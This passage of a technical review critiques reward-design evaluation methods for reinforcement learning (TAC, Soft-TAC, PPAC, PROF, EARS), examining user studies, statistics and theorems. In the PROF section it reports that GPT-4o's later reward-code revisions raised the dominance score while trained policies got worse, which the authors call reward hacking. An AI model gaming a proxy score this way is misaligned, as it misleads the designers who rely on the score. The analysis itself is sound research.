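If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n pairs can be estimated as √(a(1 − a) ÷ n). For an accuracy of 0.8, this is about 0.10 with 15 pairs and 0.03 with 148. TAC is twice the accuracy minus one, so its standard error is twice as large, or about 0.2 for a TAC of 0.6 from 15 pairs. Two rewards scored on the same pairs share some of their sampling error, so the difference between their scores can be more reliable than either score. With 15 pairs, though, changing the result on one pair still changes TAC by 0.13.

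Pairs that share a trajectory aren't independent, though. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and if the reward badly misjudges one trajectory, it can rank as many as 11 of those pairs incorrectly. For the simulated robot arm Reacher, the 2026 follow-up used a data set in which seven people each rated about 159 clips. Comparing the ratings gave an average of 9,900 pairs per person. For that many pairs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.004, which is far too small for 159 clips.

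The follow-up also checked how TAC depends on the number of labels in Gran Turismo 7. Muslimani and colleagues drew random subsets of 25 to 100 from 118 preferences and found that the average score hardly changed with subset size. They conclude that TAC is robust with few labels. However, the average over many random subsets should be close to the full score at any size. A designer has only one set of labels, so the spread matters, and it grew as the subsets shrank.

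Clip length mattered more. People had ranked whole races, which lasted between 2,040 and 12,407 steps. Scoring clips of 500 steps or more gave similar results to scoring the full races, but scores from shorter clips agreed less well with the human rankings.

### Choosing between two rewards

For the first user study, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Each participant saw 12 ranked videos of Hungry Thirsty. The ranking was presented as a domain expert's but came from the task's true score. Participants then chose between two reward functions, four times in each of three conditions. In one condition they saw only the reward functions and the ranked videos. In another they also saw the TAC of each reward, and in the third they saw the TAC and a chart of how the rankings differed. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward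 did better than agents trained on the other one, which the researchers determined by training agents with three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

| | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Participants also took about half as long with TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the recorded times exclude the time a real expert would need to rank the videos.

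All 11 participants tried all three conditions, which gives the study more statistical power than separate groups would, and the gain in correct choices is large. However, the choices were easy ones for TAC. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the worse one averaged less than 2. Only one pair was close, at 39 against 31. The result is good evidence that TAC helps people avoid a reward that fails almost completely, but it provides very little evidence on whether TAC helps them choose between two decent ones.

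One of the failing rewards gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.2 when it is only hungry, and 1 whenever it isn't hungry. An agent that stands at the water for all 200 steps can collect at most 40. The best recorded run spent 90 steps without hunger, so it would collect at least 84. Eating can therefore earn more than drinking forever, at least in the recorded layout, yet the trained agents averaged only 1.6 steps without hunger. They probably settled for the small reward at the water and never learned to drink, walk to the food and eat. If so, at least part of the problem was that the reward was hard to learn from, which a ranking test does not measure directly.

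### Tuning eight weights

The second study, in the 2026 follow-up, was closer to real design work. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must touch down on a pad between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms: changes in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, use of each of the two engines, crashing, and landing safely. Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates set the weights to match an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of videos. Muslimani and colleagues randomly assigned six to see TAC after every change. The other five saw only the two returns for each pair, though they could have worked out much the same score by counting. Nobody trained an agent during the session.

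Afterwards, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents touched down on the pad. The average rate was 0.63 in the TAC group and 0.20 in the other, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.20. The TAC group also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Both groups made many adjustments, averaging 44 with TAC and 50 without.

The one-sided p-value for the difference in landing rates is 0.042, but the difference would not have been significant if one more participant without TAC had succeeded. In that group, four participants' rewards never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth's almost always did. With TAC, four of six participants' rewards produced a landing more than half the time, compared with one of five without it. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The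 study makes it plausible that TAC helps, but it doesn't establish by how much.

The individual results are more interesting than the averages, because they set the cheap verdict beside the trained policy for 11 different rewards.

| TAC of the final reward | Landings on the pad | Saw TAC while tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | No |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
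| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |

The four lowest-scoring rewards all failed. Three had obvious mistakes, with two rewarding the lander for moving away from the pad and one rewarding it for crashing. Among the seven rewards that scored above 0.61, TAC hardly predicts landing rate. It correctly orders ten of the 19 pairs with different landing rates, which is no better than guessing. Some differences in TAC are also too small to mean much with this number of labels.

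Two of the rewards are nearly the same, and TAC ranks them the wrong way round.

| Weight | TAC 0.68, never lands on the pad | TAC 0.62, always does |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |

The engine penalties are the most likely cause. A safe landing is worth 20 points more than a crash, but running both engines for 100 steps loses 20 points, so a slow, careful descent may score no better than a crash. The same penalties may have raised the TAC, because when both landers in a pair failed, the expert preferred the one that crashed quickly and saved fuel to the one that hovered before crashing. That preference is sensible, but a reward that reflects it too strongly could discourage an agent early in training from using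 the engines at all.

The reward with a TAC of 0.73 failed for a different reason. It was sparse, giving 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing otherwise, and agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time.

### Soft-TAC: training on the score

If people spend dozens of adjustments raising a number, a computer might as well do it. TAC itself is unsuitable for the usual training methods, which nudge the weights in whichever direction improves the score. A small nudge usually leaves every pair in the same order, so TAC doesn't move. *Soft-TAC*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in the 2026 follow-up, replaces the abrupt switch from wrong to right with a smooth curve:

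Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. With α = 1, a pair counts as 0.10 if the preferred trajectory leads by 0.1 points, 0.76 if it leads by one point and 0.995 if it leads by three. As α grows, every correct pair approaches 1 and every wrong pair approaches −1, so Soft-TAC approaches TAC. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC.

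The standard alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which Christiano and colleagues used with the Bradley-Terry model. It maximises the average *logarithm* of the probability that the model assigns to the person's choices. Because tanh is a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry curve, Soft-TAC in effect maximises the average probability itself, with differences in return doubled. The two methods differ most on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the preferred run is ten points behind, the cross-entropy loss is about 10 and still produces a large update to the weights. The Soft-TAC loss is about 2, close to its maximum, and produces almost no update. Such pairs therefore have little effect on training with Soft-TAC, which helps if the label was a mistake and hurts if it was right.

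A theorem in the follow-up says when giving up is safe. Suppose the label on a pair is wrong with probability η, which may differ from pair to pair. For any prediction, the loss under one label and the loss under the opposite label add up to 2. The expected loss with noisy labels is therefore

(1 − η) × L + η × (2 − L) = (1 − 2η) × L + 2η

where L is the loss with the correct label. As long as η is below one half, noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, but a reward with L = 0 on every pair is still the best possible. Cross-entropy lacks this symmetry, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

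The theorem holds only in the limit of very large α and unlimited data, and only if some available reward function ranks every pair correctly. If none does, noise can change which reward function fits best, because the factor 1 − 2η gives noisy pairs less weight than clean ones. The experiments used α = 1, and no fitted reward for Lunar Lander matched all the labels. The theorem also doesn't cover pairs that most people rank wrongly, for example because the video doesn't show a dangerous force, since η is then above one half.

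### Results, and the gap to the default rewards

Muslimani and colleagues fitted rewards with both losses and trained agents on those rewards. In Lunar Lander they fitted the eight weights to the expert's 148 labels. In Reacher and Hopper they trained neural networks on other people's ratings, taken from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* by Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor. In Gran Turismo 7 they fitted only one or two weights and kept the rest of the default reward.

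| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return (higher is better) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Outside Gran Turismo, none of the differences between the two losses is statistically significant. Reacher comes closest (p = 0.055), but nearly two thirds of that difference comes from one of the seven people whose ratings trained the models. The default rewards outperform the learned ones by a much larger margin. In Reacher and Hopper, the default reward has an unfair advantage because it also defines the score, but Lunar Lander has an independent measure of success and the default reward still does much better there.

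For the lap times, Muslimani and colleagues labelled 1,429 pairs of solo laps by which lap was faster, and fitted a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised this weight from the default of 1 to about 7, and cross-entropy lowered it to about 0.5. The resulting rewards had nearly the same TAC scores, 0.97 and 0.965, despite a difference of seven seconds per lap, because both ordered nearly all the recorded laps correctly. TAC also levelled off in a later comparison of reward models.

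They also used 118 labels to fit the weights for overtaking and collisions, aiming to produce aggressive and timid drivers. The aggressive reward had a TAC of 0.77. Under it, cars collided with others 24 times per race, compared with 9 under the default, but they didn't attempt more overtakes or finish higher.

The timid reward had a TAC of −0.27, which means it ordered most pairs the wrong way round. Despite this poor score, cars trained with it had 1.0 collisions per race, compared with 4.4 under the default reward, and left the track a quarter as often. The fixed weights, such as the one for progress, probably dominated the ranking of whole races, so that fitting the other weights could not overcome them. But removing the reward for overtaking and penalising collisions more heavily still changed what the cars learned.

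Part of the contrast between the two styles comes from how Muslimani and colleagues chose among saved versions of each policy. They picked the most aggressive version for the aggressive style and the most timid version for the timid style, and did the same for the default reward. The default policy has 9 collisions in one comparison and 4.4 in the other only because of this choice.

### What is left of the test after fitting

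In Lunar Lander, the ten rewards fitted with Soft-TAC had TAC scores between 0.81 and 0.88, and agents trained on them landed on the pad 70% of the time. Agents trained on the default reward landed there every time, even though its TAC was only 0.62. A designer choosing by TAC would therefore have rejected the reward with the highest landing rate.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The fitted rewards were scored on the same labels used to fit their weights, so their high scores mainly show that the fitting worked. The same applies, less strongly, to the rewards that people tuned by hand. With eight weights, 15 pairs and dozens of attempts, a participant can find weights that suit those pairs but few others.

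New labels make TAC a proper test again, as long as nobody repeatedly uses them to choose between versions. Another option is to compare the fitted reward with a known true one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for five reward-learning methods, using runs from training. The paper's own method had the highest TAC on two of the three tasks, with 0.72 on walking and 0.63 on standing, but on running it reached 0.60 while an older method reached 0.88. EARS, a method for designing rewards without running the environment, also uses TAC to judge its results.

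New labels solve only part of the problem if they come from the same kinds of run as the old ones. Fitting removes the errors that those runs expose but can leave others, such as errors on behaviour that appears only when an agent trains on the new reward. Recording that behaviour takes at least one training run, which may still be worthwhile because the recordings can be added to the ranking test for every later candidate.

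## The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient: ranking a series of policies

New labels can also fail to expose a bad reward when the pairs are too easy. If every pair sets an expert's run against a mediocre one, a reward function can have serious faults and still rank all the pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues criticise the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) on these grounds, arguing that it is hard to tell a very good reward from a moderately good one using pairwise comparisons. Their alternative, the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC), uses labelled pairs to build a series of policies that moves gradually from the rejected to the preferred behaviour, then tests whether the candidate reward ranks the whole series correctly.

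### What PPAC assumes about the pairs

PPAC starts from N pairs of trajectories, with each pair sharing a starting state. Wang and colleagues assume that one policy produced all the preferred trajectories and another produced all the rejected ones. They also assume that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who behaves optimally under the true reward.

They call these assumptions plausible, but ordinary preference data often violate them. In the first section's ten drawer pairs, the run where the arm slips off the handle is the worse run in two pairs and the better run in a third, so PPAC would count it as both rejected and expert behaviour.

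A designer who has recordings of an optimal expert could also train a policy to imitate the expert, without a reward function. A reward function is still useful if the policy must handle situations that the recordings don't include, but PPAC provides little information about those situations.

### From pairs to a ranked series

PPAC has five steps.

1. Estimate the expert's *action values* from the preferred trajectories. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and letting the expert take over afterwards.
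2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the first policy in the series.
3. Improve this policy in small steps towards the expert, and keep K of the resulting policies, spaced roughly evenly by estimated value.
4. Run each of the K policies several times from the starting state of every pair, and average the discounted returns under the candidate reward.
5. For each starting state, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the candidate's order and the order of the series. PPAC is the average of these correlations.

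Wang and colleagues call the third step *Demonstration-Guided Policy Improvement* (DGPI). Each update makes an action more likely if the expert's action values favour it:

new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) ÷ α)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the old policy's average Q in state s. A larger α makes each update smaller. For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to take an action with Q = 10 or one with Q = 5. With α = 5, one update raises the probability of the better action from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%.

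Spearman's correlation compares each policy's place in the two orders. If d is the difference between the two places and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (K(K² − 1))

With five policies, a candidate that swaps two neighbours scores 0.9 and one that reverses the whole series scores −1. A candidate scores 0.7 whether it moves the best policy down to third place or the worst policy up to third place. Moving the best policy down is more worrying, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward function ranks highest.

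### Does every step improve the policy?

The method relies on knowing the true order of the series. An exact DGPI update doesn't always raise the policy's true value from every state, although Wang and colleagues state that it does. The action values are calculated as if the expert takes over after one action, but the policy has to continue by itself.

In an invented counterexample, a robot can take a long, safe route worth 5, or a narrow bridge worth 10 if it gets across and 0 if it falls. The expert always gets across, so choosing the bridge has an action value of 10. The rejected policy chooses each route half the time, but gets across the bridge only 1% of the time. Four DGPI updates with α = 5 give the following series.

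| Policy | Chooses the bridge | Gets across | Value if the expert takes over after the first choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 7.50 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 73% | 7% | 8.66 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 88% | 36% | 9.40 | 3.73 |
| 4 | 95% | 80% | 9.76 | 7.89 |
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 9.91 | 9.59 |

The second policy is worse than the first because it chooses the bridge more often before it has learned to cross. The true value would still fall at the start if the steps were smaller. Wang and colleagues space out their K policies by the value in the fourth column, which rises throughout and so doesn't show this fall. On this series, the true reward itself would score only 0.9.

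The action values are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate them with SPOIL, an algorithm from *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025). SPOIL alternates between finding the function Q under which the expert's recorded actions score higher than the current policy's actions by the widest margin, and shifting the policy towards actions with a high Q.

Moulin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, this produces a policy whose return is close to the expert's. PPAC requires the final Q to match the expert's action values, which they don't prove. If the imitating policy behaved exactly like the expert, the margin would be zero for every possible Q, so SPOIL would have no basis for choosing the right one.

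There is a more general reason to doubt that recordings of an expert can reveal the action values. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so anyone who knew the expert's exact action values and how the environment works could calculate the true reward. *IQ-Learn* (2021), which describes an earlier method for learning action values from an expert, proves a one-to-one relation between action values and rewards, using a slightly different definition of action value. But Wang and colleagues themselves call recovering the exact reward from demonstrations an ill-posed problem, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that IQ-Learn doesn't identify a unique reward without an extra condition.

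Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same number to the values of all actions in a state doesn't affect DGPI, because the number cancels out of A(s, a). But the relative values of two bad actions do matter, and an expert who never takes either gives no direct evidence about them. For example, watching an arm that always opens the drawer doesn't show us whether it is worse to leave the drawer shut or to pull the cabinet over.

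Even a poor estimate of Q may give a usable series. As long as the estimate favours the expert's actions, DGPI will move the policy towards the expert, and most policies near the end of the series will probably be better than most near the beginning.

### Five rewards on two tasks

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on ten random layouts of DoorKey and on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. In DoorKey, an agent on a small grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The true reward is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) for success.

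On each task they trained an agent with the true reward and treated it as the expert. A half-trained version of the same agent supplied the rejected trajectories. They recorded five trajectories from each policy for every DoorKey layout, and 50 from each policy on HalfCheetah. The series had five policies on DoorKey and 20 on HalfCheetah.

They then scored five candidate rewards, listed here in their intended order of quality:

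- the true reward
- the true reward with potential-based shaping
- the true reward plus a small bonus for a second goal (reaching a distractor square in DoorKey, keeping a particular height in HalfCheetah)
- the same with a large bonus
- an uninformative reward, constant in DoorKey and random in HalfCheetah

For comparison, they computed TAC and a measure of distance from the true reward that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *STARC*. They also tried PPAC with two other series of policies. The noise series adds more and more noise to a policy that imitates the expert. The imitation series consists of saved versions of a policy that is learning to imitate the expert by fooling a classifier.

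These are the results for DoorKey. A lower STARC distance is better, and for the other measures a higher score is better.

| Candidate reward | STARC distance | TAC | PPAC, noise series | PPAC, imitation series | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Shaped | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
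| Constant | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

And these are the results for HalfCheetah.

| Candidate reward | STARC distance | TAC | PPAC, noise series | PPAC, imitation series | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
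| Random | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

PPAC reproduces the intended order on both tasks, while TAC gives the first four rewards a perfect score.

The top row is also a check on the series, because the true reward should rank every policy correctly. The DoorKey score of 0.98 would result from swapping two neighbouring policies in one of every five rankings. The problem in the bridge example therefore seems to have had little effect on these tasks. But a designer without the true reward can't run this check on a new task.

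The noise series did nearly as well as DGPI on HalfCheetah, without needing any action values. It did badly on DoorKey, and even the true reward scored only 0.83.

STARC's poor result probably comes more from sampling than from the measure itself. Wang and colleagues criticise STARC for giving a shaped reward a nonzero distance, when shaping should leave the distance at zero. Skalse and colleagues had already reported the same error on the robot arm Reacher, where they estimated a distance of about 0.9 for a shaped reward whose true distance was zero. They explain that the estimate adds up absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The rewards were still ranked in the expected order on Reacher, but on HalfCheetah the small-bonus reward came out closer to the true reward than the shaped one did.

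### Pairs, or one easy pair?

Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise preferences aren't enough to make fine distinctions between rewards. Their experiment doesn't show this, because TAC and PPAC were tested on different behaviour. TAC was tested only on the expert and the half-trained agent, so all its comparisons repeated the same contrast. PPAC was tested on 5 or 20 policies, many of them close in quality.

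A ranking of five policies is equivalent to ten pairwise comparisons. TAC can use all ten, because Muslimani and colleagues defined it for policies as well as single trajectories. A candidate reward function that moves the best of five policies down to third place gets two of the ten pairs wrong. Its TAC would be 0.6 and its Spearman correlation 0.7, so TAC would have detected the fault too. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of reward learning with several objectives, computes TAC this way for a whole population of policies.

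The two other versions of PPAC also suggest that the choice of policies matters more than the choice of coefficient. All three versions use Spearman's correlation, but with the imitation series on HalfCheetah, the first four rewards scored between 0.95 and 0.98. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policies being too close in value. A fair comparison would use the DGPI series for TAC too, and TAC would then probably separate the five rewards about as well as PPAC does.

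### High scores for uninformative rewards

The constant reward scored −0.94, although one would expect an uninformative reward to score about 0. This is probably because a DoorKey run ends at the goal, so a constant positive reward gives slower agents a higher total and reverses the series.

With a reward of −1 at every step, the order would flip and the score would be +0.94. That would be reasonable, since the agent loses less reward by reaching the goal sooner. But the change in score conflicts with Wang and colleagues' proposition that adding a constant to the reward leaves PPAC unchanged. The proposition holds when all runs have the same length, whereas DoorKey's runs vary in length.

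The HalfCheetah result is harder to excuse. HalfCheetah runs normally all have the same length, so the random reward probably scored −0.93 because it happened to favour slower running. Reversing that reward's sign would give an equally random reward that scores +0.93, well above the 0.75 for the true reward with a small bonus.

This can happen because the 20 policies all lie on one path from a mediocre runner to a fast one. Any quantity that rises steadily along the path will rank them correctly, whether or not it is sensible to reward. Adding more policies to the same path makes the test finer but doesn't add new kinds of behaviour.

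### Would the second goal harm a trained agent?

Wang and colleagues decided the quality ranking of the five rewards when they designed them. Their main results don't include any policies trained on the altered rewards, so there is no independent evidence that the small-bonus reward is worse in practice.

A small bonus may do almost no harm. Suppose DoorKey allows 640 steps and the distractor square gives a one-time bonus of 0.05. A ten-step detour to the square lowers the true reward by 0.9 × 10 ÷ 640, or about 0.014. An agent trained with this bonus would probably collect it and then reach the goal, with a true return only slightly below the best possible. If so, TAC's score of 1.00 would predict the training result better than PPAC's 0.64.

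If the square gives a reward of 0.05 at every step, though, an agent that stands there for 600 steps collects 30, far more than the reward for reaching the goal. Training on that reward would encourage the agent to stall, so even a coefficient of 0.64 would be too high. The effect of a small bonus depends on how often the agent can collect it.

PPAC also detects a second goal only indirectly. The policies in the series progress towards the expert's behaviour, and none of them aims for the distractor. The bonus changes their order only if some of them visit the square more often than others. If none of them visited it, PPAC would give the same score as for the true reward even with a bonus of 100, although an agent trained on that reward might still find the square.

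Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a high score "certifies adequacy only within the coverage of the provided trajectories". They also warn that a small data set can make the estimated action values, and therefore the order of the series, unreliable. The amount of data needed could be large. In Moulin and colleagues' bound for general function classes, which include neural networks, halving the permitted error requires roughly 16 times as many expert samples.

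### The cost of running the policies

PPAC avoids training a policy on each candidate reward, but it still needs the environment. DGPI uses runs of each policy to train the next one, and each finished policy must then run from every starting state. On HalfCheetah, running 20 policies from 50 starting states takes at least 1,000 runs.

The series doesn't depend on the candidate reward, so a designer can store its runs and reuse them for every later candidate. Comparing many rewards in a simulator with PPAC therefore takes little compute. PPAC would be much less practical on a real robot, because someone would have to repeatedly return the robot to the same starting states and let it run policies known to be poor.

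## PROF and EARS: designing rewards without running the environment

CARD and PPAC both need new runs of the environment while the designer is working on the reward function. That is a serious drawback if runs are slow or could hurt someone, as with insulin dosing. PROF and EARS design a reward function without running the environment. Neither can use a training run to catch mistakes during design, so both depend heavily on comparisons between trajectories.

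### PROF's dominance score

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends CARD's approach to *offline imitation learning*. The designer starts with one recording of an expert and a fixed dataset of other recordings, all without rewards. A language model writes several reward functions as code. PROF picks one and uses it to add a reward to every recorded step, and a learning algorithm then trains a policy on those recordings alone.

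To pick a reward function, PROF gives each candidate a *dominance score* between 0 and 1:

1. Add up the candidate reward over the expert's run to get its return, R.
2. Set a threshold λ slightly above R, at 1.01 × R if R is positive and 0.99 × R if it is negative.
3. Make 10,000 noisy copies of the expert's run by adding random noise to the recorded states and actions. The noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the recording's own. The last step stays as it was, because it often decides whether the run succeeded.
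4. Calculate the share of dataset runs that return no more than λ and the share of noisy copies that return less than λ. The dominance score is the average of the two shares.

The dense drawer reward from earlier gives 1 per step of contact and 10 for opening. If the expert opens the drawer after 20 steps of contact, its return R is 30 and the threshold λ is 30.3. If the dataset has five runs, with returns of 60, 90, 200, 12 and 0, only two fall below the threshold. All the noisy copies fall below it, since the arm already touches the handle at every step and noise can't add contact. The score is therefore (0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.7. CARD's test passed this reward because the test divides each return by the run's length, which PROF does not do.

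The 1% margin allows for other runs in the dataset that are as good as the expert's, but it also counts ties as wins. A reward of 1 at every step gives every 1,000-step run a return of 1,000. The threshold is then 1,010, so this reward gets a perfect score despite containing no information. Without the margin, it would score 0.5. A language model is unlikely to write a constant reward, but it might well write a large bonus for staying upright plus a small term for the actual task. If the small term changes returns by less than 1%, the score can't show whether that term is right.

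Every comparison also involves the expert, so a reward function that ranks the expert first gets a perfect score even if it orders the other runs randomly. But the policy will learn from those other runs too.

### From scores to new code

In the main experiments, GPT-4o first writes five reward functions. PROF then shows it the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones and asks it to explain why the first is better, suggest improvements and rewrite it. PROF does this five times independently, adds the five new functions to the pool and starts the next round. After the last round, PROF selects the function with the highest dominance score in the whole pool. Scoring a function takes only a few minutes.

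PROF scores the original rewards, but the policy trains on rewards rescaled to a fixed range, by default 0 to 2 for most of the locomotion experiments and −2 to 0 for the other tasks. Rescaling doesn't affect the ranking of runs with equal lengths, but it can change the ranking when lengths differ, as they do for the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d, whose runs end early if they fall. Suppose a good run gets −0.5 per step for 1,000 steps and a bad one gets −0.6 per step for 100 steps. The totals are −500 and −60, so the original code ranks the bad run higher. If rescaling adds 1 to every step, the totals become 500 and 40, and the good run ranks higher. The dominance score can therefore reject a reward that would have worked after rescaling, or accept one that wouldn't.

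For a few tasks, Sun and colleagues changed the range to improve performance. A designer who can't test policies couldn't tune it this way.

### The score went up and the policies got worse

Unlike CARD's, these experiments give some idea of how the ranking relates to the trained policies. Sun and colleagues used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded runs, and tested the final policies in the simulator. A random policy scores about 0 on each dataset and an expert about 100. The table shows total scores for nine locomotion datasets, six datasets of a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) and eight of a robot hand (Adroit). SEABO is an earlier method that gives higher rewards for behaviour closer to the expert's.

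| Reward used in training | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 692.4 | 378.0 | 116.4 | 1,186.8 |
| SEABO | 713.3 | 400.8 | 153.6 | 1,267.7 |
| PROF, no revision | 686.4 | 397.8 | 129.2 | 1,213.4 |
| PROF, one round | 724.8 | 405.8 | 124.4 | 1,255.0 |
| PROF, two rounds | 719.1 | 409.4 | 150.1 | 1,278.6 |
| PROF, three rounds | 700.0 | 404.4 | 130.6 | 1,235.0 |

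PROF's rewards produced better policies overall than the true reward did, even without revision. In AntMaze this is probably because the true reward is sparse, while PROF's code also rewards progress. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 102% over the true reward on Adroit, but this figure is misleading because one of the eight datasets contributes a 400% gain, from a score of 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale where an expert gets 100.

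The highest dominance score in the pool can't fall from one round to the next, because the old functions stay in the pool, but the policies got worse after the first round on locomotion and after the second on the other tasks. Based on the spread across five training seeds, the decline on locomotion from one to three rounds is about three standard errors. The final declines on AntMaze and Adroit are only about one standard error each, so they could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues ran the reward search only once per dataset, so another search might produce its best policies at a different round.

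Someone who relied on the dominance score alone would have kept the third round's result, which did worse than SEABO overall. Sun and colleagues recommend one round for simple tasks and two for harder ones, but they learned this only by testing the policies.

On one AntMaze dataset, the third round changed the reward code by adding random noise to the reward for moving forward. The dominance score rose, but the policy's score fell from 75.8 to 71.0. With a random reward, scoring the same code twice can give different results, so part of the rise may have been luck. On a Walker2d dataset, the third round added a penalty for changes in the height and angle of the torso. The dominance score rose there too, but the policy scored 77.8, compared with 82.4 after the first round. Sun and colleagues call these changes reward hacking because they raise the dominance score without improving the reward.

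Some errors did no obvious harm. The prompt for Walker2d gave the permitted torso height as 0.8 to 1.0, but the simulator's code allows heights up to 2.0. The first-round reward function follows the prompt and penalises heights above 1.0, yet the policy trained on it scored 82.4, compared with 73.8 for the policy trained on the true reward.

Sun and colleagues don't report a correlation between dominance scores and policy scores, or what happens when a policy trains on a low-scoring candidate. Even the version with no revision uses the ranking to choose among five functions, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributes and how much is due to GPT-4o writing decent reward functions in the first place.

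### When noise is a fair stand-in for bad behaviour

For many rewards, the half of the dominance score that comes from the noisy copies is almost guaranteed to be perfect. Suppose the reward is forward speed, with a mean and standard deviation both equal to v per step. The expert's return over 1,000 steps is 1,000v, and the margin is 10v. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05v per step changes the total by only about 0.05v × √1,000, or 1.6v, so practically every copy falls below the threshold. The same is true of a reward for running backwards, because the threshold is again 10v above the expert's return, so only the dataset runs can give these two rewards different scores.

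Noise has more effect on rewards with sudden jumps. PROF's reward for opening a door, after two rounds, gives a bonus of 20 whenever the latch turns past a certain angle, so a hand could collect it repeatedly by turning the latch back and forth. Noise near that angle could trigger the bonus several times and reveal the fault, if the extra reward were large enough to exceed the margin. (Here the reward for holding the door fully open is much larger, so the loophole probably doesn't matter.)

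Noisy copies are a reasonable substitute for failures that look like the expert's behaviour with some jitter, such as those caused by a shaky motor. But small, random noise won't turn an expert's run into one where the arm stalls or pulls the cabinet over. Even for jittery failures, noisy copies leave out the consequences of each error. If a real walking robot applies slightly the wrong force, it may lean further and further until it falls. In a noisy copy, the next recorded state is still close to the expert's. The noise series that Wang and colleagues tried with PPAC did include such consequences, because they ran the noisy policies in the environment.

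The copies cause a further problem if the candidate reward is a neural network rather than readable code. They are physically impossible in small ways because the positions no longer match the speeds, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* reports that learned rewards give inaccurate values on data unlike their training data. The paper proposes a comparison method that keeps to transitions similar to the training data.

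The dataset runs are better evidence, especially in PROF's setting. The learning algorithm in the main experiments avoids estimating the value of actions that are missing from the recordings, so a policy trained this way has fewer chances to discover a completely new exploit than one that explores freely. It can still combine recorded behaviour in new ways. With another offline algorithm, PROF's policy scored 54.3 on a HalfCheetah dataset whose best recorded run scored 45.0.

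### EARS: preferences over imagined trajectories

EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, doesn't need recordings at all. It works in two stages.

In the first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list what people might care about, discard anything that can't be measured from the observations, and write a Python function for each remaining feature. For setting pandemic lockdown rules, the features might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The model also guesses the range of each feature's total over a run. For example, a feature that ranges from 0 to 1 per step has a total between 0 and 192 in the pandemic task, which lasts 192 steps.

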